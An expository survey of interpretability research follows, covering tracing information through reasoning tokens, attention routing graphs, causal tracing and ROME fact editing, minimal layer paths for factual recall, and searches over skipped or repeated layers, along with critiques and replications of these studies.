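Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that information flow routes count only direct contributions from the input to the answer. The original search does follow chains through intermediate positions, but it stops at the embeddings. If a model given a photograph has written "badge", the search can lead back to that word but not to the part of the picture that caused the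 model to write it.

In one example, the relevant part of the picture was an officer's cap. Direct contributions ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, but adding up all paths through the generated words raised it to 2nd. Another test hid the image and restored its patches in order of importance. On one set of questions, adding up paths scored 0.600 for how quickly the model's original response became likely again, compared with 0.539 for information flow routes.

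### A routing graph from attention alone

Keeping only the attention edges simplifies the graph further. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) builds such graphs to decide which tokens to reward when training reasoning models, but does not claim that attention fully explains the reasoning. In September 2026, Manvi and Tajreen tested whether the edges in such a graph affect the answer in *Attention as a Routing Graph*.

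Each node is a token position, and each edge means that a particular head at one position attends to another. An edge's score is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. The method excludes the token at the start of the text, which often attracts attention for no useful reason. It starts from the last position and keeps the 15 highest-scoring edges, then does the same for the positions those edges lead to, for four steps in total. It doesn't require each step to also lead to an earlier layer, so the edges may not form chains that information could follow.

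To test the result, Manvi and Tajreen set the attention weights on these edges to zero, rescaled the others and measured how far the score fell. For induction, the score was the logit of the right token, and for the name task it was the logit difference. They compared the drop with the average for ten random sets of the same number of edges, using 100 prompts for each row:

| Task and model | Edges (average) | Drop, chosen edges | Drop, random edges | Prompts where random did as much damage or more |
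|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Names, GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

Finding the edges takes one run, and testing them takes about a dozen more. Patching every head of GPT-2 small once takes 145.

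The search typically failed when it followed a high-scoring edge to an irrelevant token or when the real path was longer than four steps. Keeping only 5 edges per step made the method unreliable, and using only the late layers made it fail. On induction prompts, the search nearly always found heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8 of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had identified, but it only sometimes found the later heads of the known circuit. Breaking a path can ruin the model's answer even if the search has found only part of that path.

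Random edges are also a weak baseline. A 14-token prompt has 144 × 91 = 13,104 edges of this kind in GPT-2 small, and most attention weights are tiny, so a random set of 195 removes far less attention than the chosen set. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this difference explains part of the gap. They expect the gap to shrink against random sets with the same total attention weight, which would be a fairer comparison, but they have not measured by how much.

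## Which layers a model needs to recall a fact

A graph built only from attention edges leaves out the MLP blocks, where many researchers think language models store facts. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model must supply a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised example of how an MLP block could do this. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of an MLP block at that position responds strongly to the two names together. The second matrix turns that response into associations such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls, which the block adds to the residual stream.

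### Tracing facts to MLP blocks

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such associations in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores its internal values.
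2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one of the stored values, then measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

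Meng and colleagues then restored the stream in one layer while holding the MLP blocks at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The model therefore seemed to need the MLP blocks in between to recall the fact. The researchers proposed that these middle blocks add facts about the subject to the stream, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

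In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, they stopped the final position from attending to the subject for several layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The early MLP blocks had already added many related words to the residual stream at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens there included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

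In about 70% of cases, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer, and the weights of these heads often held associations between subjects and attributes. For "Beats Music is owned by", the residual stream at "Music" may therefore not fully encode "Apple", and a later head may supply part of the fact.

Not every model fits this account. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that restoring early attention outputs in small Qwen models helped more than restoring MLP outputs. Their evidence was mixed. Corrupting the same attention blocks again barely reduced the recovery, but a harsher test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, did support a larger role for attention.

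The result of a trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for tracing and editing facts, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the phrasing. It therefore warns against using causal tracing to pick out a single layer.

### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

If a particular MLP block stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The activations for "Space Needle" are a key, k, and the block's output is the matching value, Wk. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME first searches for a value v that would produce this answer, then changes the matrix to

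W′ = W + (v − Wk)bᵀ

where b is a vector scaled so that bᵀk = 1. For the Space Needle, the block now outputs Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other input x, the edit adds (bᵀx)(v − Wk), and ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to choose a b that keeps this addition small.

They tested such edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 facts with false alternatives, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits in layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. On average across many facts, the best places to edit were close to those that tracing had found.

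The match between tracing and editing results disappeared when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one in nine of the model's 28 layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers with a larger tracing effect. But in most layers the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and in layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

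These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

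### Finding a path for one fact

Causal tracing restores a value and measures the recovery, but it does not show how many layers the model needed to compute that value. To find this out, Hochman and colleagues removed layers. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a small set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer "German". They call the result a minimal attribute-computation path. Their method uses two patching operations and a search.

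The *lock* operation finds where the path can end. It copies the residual stream at the positions of "Angela Merkel" after some layer to every later layer at those positions. The later layers can no longer change the representation of the name, but the other tokens can still attend to it. The researchers lock the stream after the embedding, then after each successive layer, until the model answers "German". In their example, this happens at layer 9, counting from 0.

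The *isolate* operation tests a candidate path, such as layers 4 and 8. Merkel's name passes only through the layers on the path, and the bypassed layers below 8 receive the values for Bill Gates at the name's positions. If "is" attends to the name in one of these bypassed layers, it reads the values for Gates. If the model needs Merkel's values in those layers, it should tend to answer "English".

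The search builds the path from the bottom by always making the longest jump that works:

1. From the embedding, it looks for the highest layer, up to layer 9, that can receive the embedding directly. A jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", while a jump to layer 4 preserves "German".
2. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8.
3. The search ends when locking the name after the latest path layer gives the right answer, or when the path reaches layer 9.

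When the search tests a jump, it runs all the layers above the landing point. The jump must preserve the answer both when every later layer processes the name and when the name is locked after layer 9.

#### Whether the paths are minimal

In a minimal path, removing any layer loses the answer. The search is meant to guarantee this by always jumping as far as possible. For example, if the path goes from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8, leaving out layer 4 would require a jump from the embedding straight to layer 8, which the search has already ruled out.

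This argument holds only if running an extra layer never hurts. When the search tried the jump to layer 8, layer 9 also processed the name. That attempt failed, but layer 8 might have succeeded without layer 9.

Running every layer sometimes delays the answer. Hochman and colleagues let the search stop before the layer that the lock operation found, because a path that skips layers may be ready sooner than the full model. This seems to have happened in the Merkel example. With all layers running, the name was ready only after layer 9, but the path through layers 4 and 8 ended one layer earlier, so the skipped layers had delayed the answer.

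Some of the reported paths may therefore contain a layer that could be removed. Deleting each layer of a finished path in turn would test this directly. The search also follows only one sequence of jumps, so it can miss shorter paths that begin with a shorter jump.

### How many layers the paths skip

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, using only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. The primary path is the one that ends at or before the layer found by locking.

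| Primary paths | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean layer at which the answer is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Layers are numbered from 0, so a path that reaches layer 4 without skipping any contains five layers and the embedding, for a length of 6. Llama paths end at layer 4.61 on average, so their average length would be 4.61 + 2 = 6.61 if they skipped no layers. Their actual average length is 5.91, so they skip an average of 0.7 layers.

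About two thirds of the primary paths in Llama use every layer from 0 to the point where the answer becomes available. The rest skip about two layers each. Most paths in Qwen have gaps, but those paths skip only about 2.5 layers on average. The Merkel path, which skips seven of the first nine layers, illustrates skipping clearly but is not typical. For Llama, how early the paths end is a stronger finding than the gaps. On average, the model needs to process the name in only about five of its 32 layers.

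Causal tracing gives a similar result for Llama. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing facts, traced the same two models and found the strongest effects in layers 2 to 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, peaking at layer 4. In Qwen3 8B, the effects were strongest in layers 8 to 17, mostly after the point where locking the name already preserves the answer. Both results can be correct, because the later MLP blocks may write information that the stream already contains. Restoring their outputs would then help a corrupted run even though the normal run doesn't need them.

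The paths also varied with the type of fact. For example, finding a place's continent sometimes took fewer layers than finding a company's headquarters. But the ranking of fact types by number of layers differed between the two models, and between the primary paths and the deeper ones that Hochman and colleagues found next, so the continent example is only weak evidence that specific facts need more processing.

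### Alternative and hybrid paths

To look for other paths, the researchers let the search jump past the layer found by locking, as far as the model's last layer. This produced a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths ended at layer 13.93 on average in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. They were also longer, with an average length of 9.47 in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and skipped about 6.5 and 10 layers, respectively.

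The search always takes the longest jump it can, so finding deep paths was unsurprising once the search had no constraints. The existence of such paths is more informative. A middle layer normally receives a stream that many earlier layers have changed, but in these tests the model still produced the right answer when such a layer received a much less processed version of the name.

Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same prompt. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Some layers can therefore continue from a representation that a different set of layers produced. The researchers point out that two paths per prompt is therefore an underestimate.

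The depth of the alternative paths depended on the method. In another version of the search, the bypassed layers received a copy of Merkel's representation from the path instead of values for Gates. The primary paths hardly changed, with an average length of 5.88 instead of 5.91 in Llama and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in Qwen. But the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Layers 27 to 30 of Llama each appeared in 9% to 15% of the alternative paths, up from 1% to 3%.

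The researchers suspect that the conflicting information about Gates forced the model to compute the answer earlier. Whatever the reason, the alternative path ends near layer 14 partly because of how the experiment was set up. The stable lengths of the primary paths are better evidence about the model, but the lock operation sets the upper limit in both versions, so their end points could hardly have moved.

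Hochman and colleagues concede that the model may not use the deeper layers for this purpose in a normal run. The alternative paths might be unused remnants of training, or they might be backups, like some heads in GPT-2's name circuit. Finding that a path works when the usual one is blocked does not show which they are.

### What the later tokens need from the name

The final "is" has to get its information about Merkel through attention. Does it need only the finished representation at the end of the path, or also the values from earlier layers? The researchers used four tests, which differ in where the name's positions receive the finished representation and where they receive values for Gates:

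- **Representation knockout:** the path runs normally, but every layer after it receives values for Gates.
- **Downstream injection:** every layer after the path receives the finished representation, and all earlier layers receive values for Gates.
- **Path and continuation:** the layers on the path and all layers after it receive the finished representation, while the bypassed layers receive values for Gates.
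- **Global broadcast:** every layer receives the finished representation.

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model failed to produce the right answer:

| Test | Llama, primary | Qwen, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation knockout | 99.50 | 99.40 | 94.95 | 94.35 |
| Downstream injection | 44.50 | 56.05 | 76.60 | 76.85 |
| Path and continuation | 34.45 | 53.20 | 48.25 | 64.55 |
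| Global broadcast | 37.00 | 62.65 | 61.95 | 78.65 |

The knockout nearly always stopped the model from giving the correct answer, so later tokens evidently read the name after the path has ended. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that the final position collects information about the subject in the middle and upper layers. However, the knockout also inserts a complete representation of Gates, which pushes the model towards "English". Removing Merkel's representation without substituting someone else's might do less damage.

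With downstream injection, Llama still gave the right answer for 55.5% of the prompts. In these cases, one representation held everything that later tokens needed from the name. In the other 44.5%, the finished representation was not enough, even though locking it had worked. Locking leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so some later tokens had presumably picked up useful information from the name before the path ended.

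The global broadcast replaces the values for Gates in the earlier layers with a representation of the right person, which should help. For primary paths, the failure rate fell from 44.50% to 37.00% in Llama but rose from 56.05% to 62.65% in Qwen. A failure in these tests is therefore hard to interpret. The injected representation may lack the needed information, or an early layer may be unable to use a representation in the form that a later layer produces.

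#### Transforming the name and passing it on

A layer on the path can transform the name's representation for the next layer on the path, and it can pass information about the name to later tokens through attention. To separate these roles, Hochman and colleagues gave a path layer the values for Gates as input, but restored its output at the name's positions to what it had been on the intact path. Later tokens then received information about Gates through that layer's attention, while the next path layer still received the correct representation of Merkel. If the model answered "German", the layer's only necessary role was to transform the name's representation.

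In Llama, 50.1% of the primary paths and 80.6% of the alternative paths needed at least one layer to pass information to later tokens. In Qwen, the figures were 63.8% and 82.4%. These paths were longer than the others. In Llama, the primary ones had an average length of 7.4, compared with 4.4 for the remaining primary paths. So in about half of the cases, some information reaches the answer through other tokens, and a list such as "layers 4 and 8" does not describe a single chain in which each layer only prepares the input of the next.

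About 15% of all paths needed this transfer as early as layer 0. The researchers found this surprising, because the model should not yet have computed an attribute like "German" by that layer. This may be because the model copies the name itself to later token positions and looks up part of the fact there.

The paths also gave little sign of a separate step in which the model first identifies whom the name refers to. The researchers inserted representations from each path into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model could write out the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The test may miss an identity represented in some other form, but the model can evidently recall the fact without one that the test detects.

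### Why a skippable layer may still be in use

The paths skip layers only at the positions of the name. All 32 layers of Llama still run at "is", where the model has to combine the name with the request for a mother tongue, and experiments at the final token suggest that the upper layers are important there. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied the state of the final token from one prompt into another in four models with 28 to 36 layers. The copied state began to determine the relation in the model's answer about 10 to 16 tested layers earlier than it began to determine the entity. Information about the entity was available early at the entity's own position. A fact can therefore be ready at "Merkel" in layer 5 but not influence the final token until much later layers.

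A layer that the model can skip at the name's positions may still contribute in a normal run. The search only checks whether "German" remains the top answer. If skipping a layer lowers that answer's probability from 90% to 50%, the search can still count the layer as unnecessary. Suppose six layers each add 2 to the logit of "German", which needs a total of 5 to win. At least three layers are then needed, and any three will do, so the search could find 20 different minimal paths even though the model has only one mechanism and uses all six layers in every normal run.

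Something similar may happen in real models. *Summing Up the Facts* describes four independent mechanisms that add to the score of the right answer on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and each may be too weak to produce the answer alone. Hochman and colleagues interpret their alternative paths as multiple circuits that do the same job, but small contributions that add up across many layers could produce the same pattern.

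*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that recall can need several layers together. It traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together had an effect of 0.936, nearly as much as restoring the entire network, but restoring any single MLP layer had an effect of no more than about 0.03. A late peak that appeared when the researchers restored ten layers at a time was the sum of many small effects.

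However, a model may need several layers to recall a fact that is stored in only one. In Beckmann's example, the model must combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can look anything up, which may take several layers even if a single MLP block holds the link to basketball. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path may retrieve part of the fact, prepare the name for retrieval, or convert the result into a usable form. Their method treats attention and MLP blocks as one unit, so it cannot distinguish these roles. The evidence is therefore stronger for distributed computation than for distributed storage, though the paper claims both.

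### Whether the paths explain the editing puzzle

Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several steps, an edit could succeed by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't store the fact. The best layer to edit would then often differ from the layer that stores the fact.

They did not test this explanation with edits, and the earlier results are hard to reconcile with it. If it is right, edits should fail in layers that the path skips or never reaches. But ROME edits worked in GPT-J at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. If GPT-J's paths resemble those in Llama and Qwen, most of these layers are not necessary steps, because recall at the name's positions is complete long before layer 21. One could test the explanation by finding the path for each fact and editing the fact in layers on and off that path.

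Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have added. ROME chooses the edited layer's new output to make the model give the new answer, so that layer may have played no part in recalling the old one. Redundant paths make the puzzle harder in this respect, because the edit has to overcome every layer that still contributes "Seattle".

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. For example, an MLP block might have two activations, which are (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 0) for the Colosseum. The block's output matrix ignores the first activation, while a positive second activation would promote "Paris". Replacing both activations in a run on the Colosseum prompt with those for the Eiffel Tower therefore does not change the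 block's output.

Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers change equally. Matching the Eiffel Tower's value in that direction changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second number is now positive, which moves the model towards "Paris". The patch has activated an output that neither prompt had activated, using a difference between the landmarks that had not affected the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

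A ROME edit can do much the same by changing the weights. Wherever the activations for the Space Needle differ from those for other subjects, the edit can connect that difference to a new answer. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the edit success score fell below 0.001. Connecting such differences to new answers explains why edits succeed across a wide range of layers, even if the model doesn't need every one of those layers to recall the fact.

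Whether an edit succeeds is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach the same conclusion for model behaviour more generally. In their experiments, the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the full model to produce the desired behaviour.

Location may matter more for how well an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to retrain when removing or changing facts. Retraining the components that look up a fact made the edits hold up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to teach the model the old fact again. It also caused fewer side effects than the alternatives.

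## Running a model with some layers left out or repeated

Hochman and colleagues bypassed layers only at the token positions of a name. A researcher can also leave a layer out for every token, or run it twice. The path is then the order in which the model runs its layers.

Li and colleagues call their lists of layer numbers programs. A model with four layers normally runs the program (0, 1, 2, 3). If fᵢ stands for everything layer i does to the residual stream, including adding its output, the program (0, 1, 3) computes f₃(f₁(f₀(x))). Layer 3 then receives a stream without layer 2's contribution. In the program (0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3), layers 1 and 2 run twice, the second time on a stream that already contains their own outputs. All programs use the same weights. A program is valid for a question if the model answers the question correctly when running that program.

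### Searching for a program

To keep the search manageable, Li and colleagues change the normal layer order only by skipping or repeating segments of up to four consecutive layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and therefore 36 + 35 + 34 + 33 = 138 such segments. Each can be skipped or repeated once, so a single edit gives 276 programs, and combining two edits gives tens of thousands.

The researchers explore these programs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing software. The normal order is the root of the tree, and each branch adds an edit. One round of the search has four steps:

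1. Move down the tree from the root, choosing the program with the highest score at each fork.
2. Add a new edit to the program reached.
3. Run the model with the new program. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
4. Record the reward for the new program and for every program above it.

The score balances three aims:

score = R/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · length/D

R is a program's total recorded reward, v is its number of recorded runs, V is the number of runs in the whole search, and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours programs that have led to right answers, the second those with few runs, and the third short ones. The constants c and λ set the balance between these terms.

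Take a model with six layers that answers a question wrongly in the normal order, and let c = √2 and λ = 1. Program A skips layer 4 and has five layers. Program B repeats layers 2 and 3 and has eight. The search has made three runs, all with wrong answers: A, a variation of A, and B. The scores are

A: 0/2 + √2 · √(ln 3 / 2) − 5/6 ≈ 0.21

B: 0/1 + √2 · √(ln 3 / 1) − 8/6 ≈ 0.15

The search chooses A because A is shorter, although B has had fewer runs. It then repeats layer 2, which gives the program (0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5). If this program produces the right answer, A's score rises to 0.46 and B's to 0.33, so the search continues below A.

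### Results on maths problems

The 2026 experiments used DART-Math, a collection of maths problems in five levels of difficulty. The prompt told the models to give only the final answer, without writing out any reasoning, which helps to explain the low normal scores. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the search found at least one valid program:

| Model and level | Normal order | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
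|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, easiest | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hardest | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, easiest | 37.2 | 42.7 | 57.3 | 74.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, hardest | 10.3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easiest | 26.9 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hardest | 1.3 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, easiest | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

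Shorter programs correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the models already got right and 34.0% of those they got wrong. In three of the four models, harder questions more often needed layers skipped or repeated.

Working programs consisted mostly of short segments. Single layers made up 57.7% of segments, and over two thirds of segments had at most two consecutive layers. Most segments ran no more than twice. Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained layers are suited to short, local reuse and not to more complex programs.

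The search method may have produced part of this pattern. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the study on six models with their own version of the search, which tries many more alternatives for each question. They confirmed that combining skips and repeats works better than either alone. But with their search, only 21% to 38% of the segments were single layers in five of the six models, compared with 70% to 81% when they ran the original search on the original questions. They suspect the shares differ because the original search edits several layers at once only at the root of the tree. The finding about repeats held up better. For 74% to 86% of the solved questions, no segment in the shortest valid program ran more than twice.

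### How many of the successes are luck

The search checks each altered program's output against the right answer and keeps any program that matches. Suppose each program has a 1% chance of producing the right answer for reasons unrelated to the question. Over 200 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87%.

The chance of guessing right on each try is much higher in multiple-choice tests. In Chain-of-Layers, the 2025 forerunner of this work, Li and colleagues ran each of six models 200 times per question. The models normally scored between 24.8% and 76.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. After the search, all six scored exactly 95.8%. A model that guessed at random on every run would almost certainly hit the right option within 200 tries, so this result is weak evidence of what the models can work out. The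 identical scores suggest that something other than the models' ability set the limit.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested the objection on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. They took programs that had corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers and reran them with the same options under different letters. The programs now did worse than the normal layer order, whose accuracy hardly changed. Many of the corrections had evidently come from pushing the model towards a particular letter.

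The evidence is more mixed on DART-Math, which has no options to guess from. Valid programs corrected wrong answers close to the right one about 1.5 times as often as unrelated wrong answers, which lucky random numbers would not explain. But the corrections were fragile. When a correcting program had at least two edits, undoing one restored the wrong answer in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most programs slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached rather than add new reasoning.

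A fairer comparison gives the normal model several attempts too. For each model and level, Westerhoff and colleagues picked the five programs that had solved the most questions and tried them on 500 new questions. At least one of the five was right 43% of the time on average, compared with 37% for five random samples from the normal model. With 100 programs, the figure rose to 71%, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 100 to trust.

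The objection applies less to questions the models already answered correctly. Skipping one or two unimportant layers should often leave a right answer unchanged, so the 71.9% depends less on lucky hits. However, "shorter" here can mean shorter by a single layer.

### Choosing a program without the answer

If working programs reflect something systematic about the questions, a predictor should be able to choose one for a new question without access to the answer. Li and colleagues trained a small network, with about 2.1 million parameters, to do this, using valid programs from the search as training examples. The network receives an embedding of the question from a separate language model. For each layer, it has a learned query that attends to the question's tokens. It then predicts where segments begin and whether to skip, keep or repeat each one.

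The closest competitor is *Dr.LLM* (2025), which also learns from a tree search that has access to the correct answers. It chooses whether to skip, run or repeat each layer as the model runs, while the new predictor sets the whole program in advance. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels of DART-Math. In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

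| Model | Normal order | Predictor | *Dr.LLM* | Normal, five samples | Predictor, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 35.2 | 27.6 | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 25.1 | 32.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 32.5 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 47.0 |

With one attempt, accuracy improved much less than the search results suggested. At the easiest level, Llama's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 54.6%, or five more correct answers out of 141. The predicted programs were also barely shorter than the normal layer order. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers, they averaged 23.3 layers at the easiest level and 23.8 at the hardest.

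Three other baselines mostly reduce accuracy. ShortGPT removes the same layers for every question, while MindSkip and FlexiDepth learn which layers to skip. On Llama at the easiest level, they scored 16.3%, 14.2% and 2.1% respectively. These methods were designed mainly to save computation, so beating them is weak evidence that the predictor chooses well.

#### New datasets

Li and colleagues also applied predictors trained on DART-Math to other tests. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.4% for Llama and from 49.5% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. On MAWPS, a similar set, it rose from 71.5% to 73.7% for Llama and from 36.2% to 57.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Scores also rose in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro. Llama's score in law, for example, doubled from 17.1% to 34.3%.

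It would be surprising if a program learned from maths problems doubled a model's knowledge of law. MindSkip, one of the baselines, reduced Llama's accuracy on ASDiv from 78.4% to 9.0%, but raised its physics score on MMLU-Pro from 19.0% to 47.7%, above the new predictor's 39.0%. A method that damages simple arithmetic this badly is unlikely to improve physics, so something like the answer format had probably lowered the unmodified model's score.

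#### What the replication found

Westerhoff and colleagues traced much of the gain to the answer format. The original prompt told models to put their answer in a box and used the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. On the replication's questions, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder 43.8% of the time instead of answering. Qwen2.5-3B failed to produce a box within the 50-token limit in 99.5% of its answers. Adding one trivial example, "What is 1+1?", raised accuracy with the layers in their normal order from 22.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.1% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-3B.

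With the original prompt, data and search, the predictor improved only these two models, and the prompt had broken their format. Applying the same program to every question helped more than the predictor did. With the improved prompt, neither the predictor nor the fixed program helped.

In the replication's own setup, the predictor's first choice was the normal order in all 90 combinations of model, level and search run. The normal order makes up only 2% to 7% of the example programs in the training data, but different programs edit different layers, so "keep" is the right label for 80% to 90% of the individual decisions. A network that picks the most common label for each layer keeps them all, which is why the predictor chose the normal order.

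A fixed program did help Qwen3-32B even with the improved prompt, but again for a superficial reason. At the second-hardest level it raised accuracy from 16.6% to 33.5%, because it made the model answer at once instead of starting to reason and running out of tokens. When the researchers allowed 1,024 tokens, the model scored 70.6% with its layers in the normal order.

The replication does not explain all of the reported gains. Li and colleagues report gains for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, even though both models had few format failures. Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce these gains. In most of the replication's tests, the predictor's first five programs together also beat five random samples. But the predictor chose largely the same few programs for every question, so this advantage comes from the variety among the programs rather than from matching them to the question.

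### What the layers do in a normal run

The search shows that a model can tolerate a changed order, but not what each layer contributes when all of them run once. In Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the main subject is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers gave it grade-school maths problems and skipped one layer at a time. Veit and colleagues had judged deletions in image networks by the final error. Csordás and colleagues also measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

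relative change = ‖normal contribution − new contribution‖ ÷ ‖normal contribution‖

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If layer 50 normally adds (3, 4) to the stream but adds (3, 1) when layer 10 is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 60%. The researchers took the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that they wouldn't miss a layer that is needed only occasionally.

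Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to make important adjustments to the output without building much on each other's results.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens evidently depend mostly on what the first half computes at earlier positions. This fits the finding that recalling a fact requires only early layers at the positions of a name, while later layers still matter at the final token.

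Csordás and colleagues next checked whether models use deeper layers for harder problems. They measured depth as the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They tested only 20 examples per level, so the result doesn't rule out deeper processing for harder problems. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so a transformer can learn to vary the depth it uses.

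#### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

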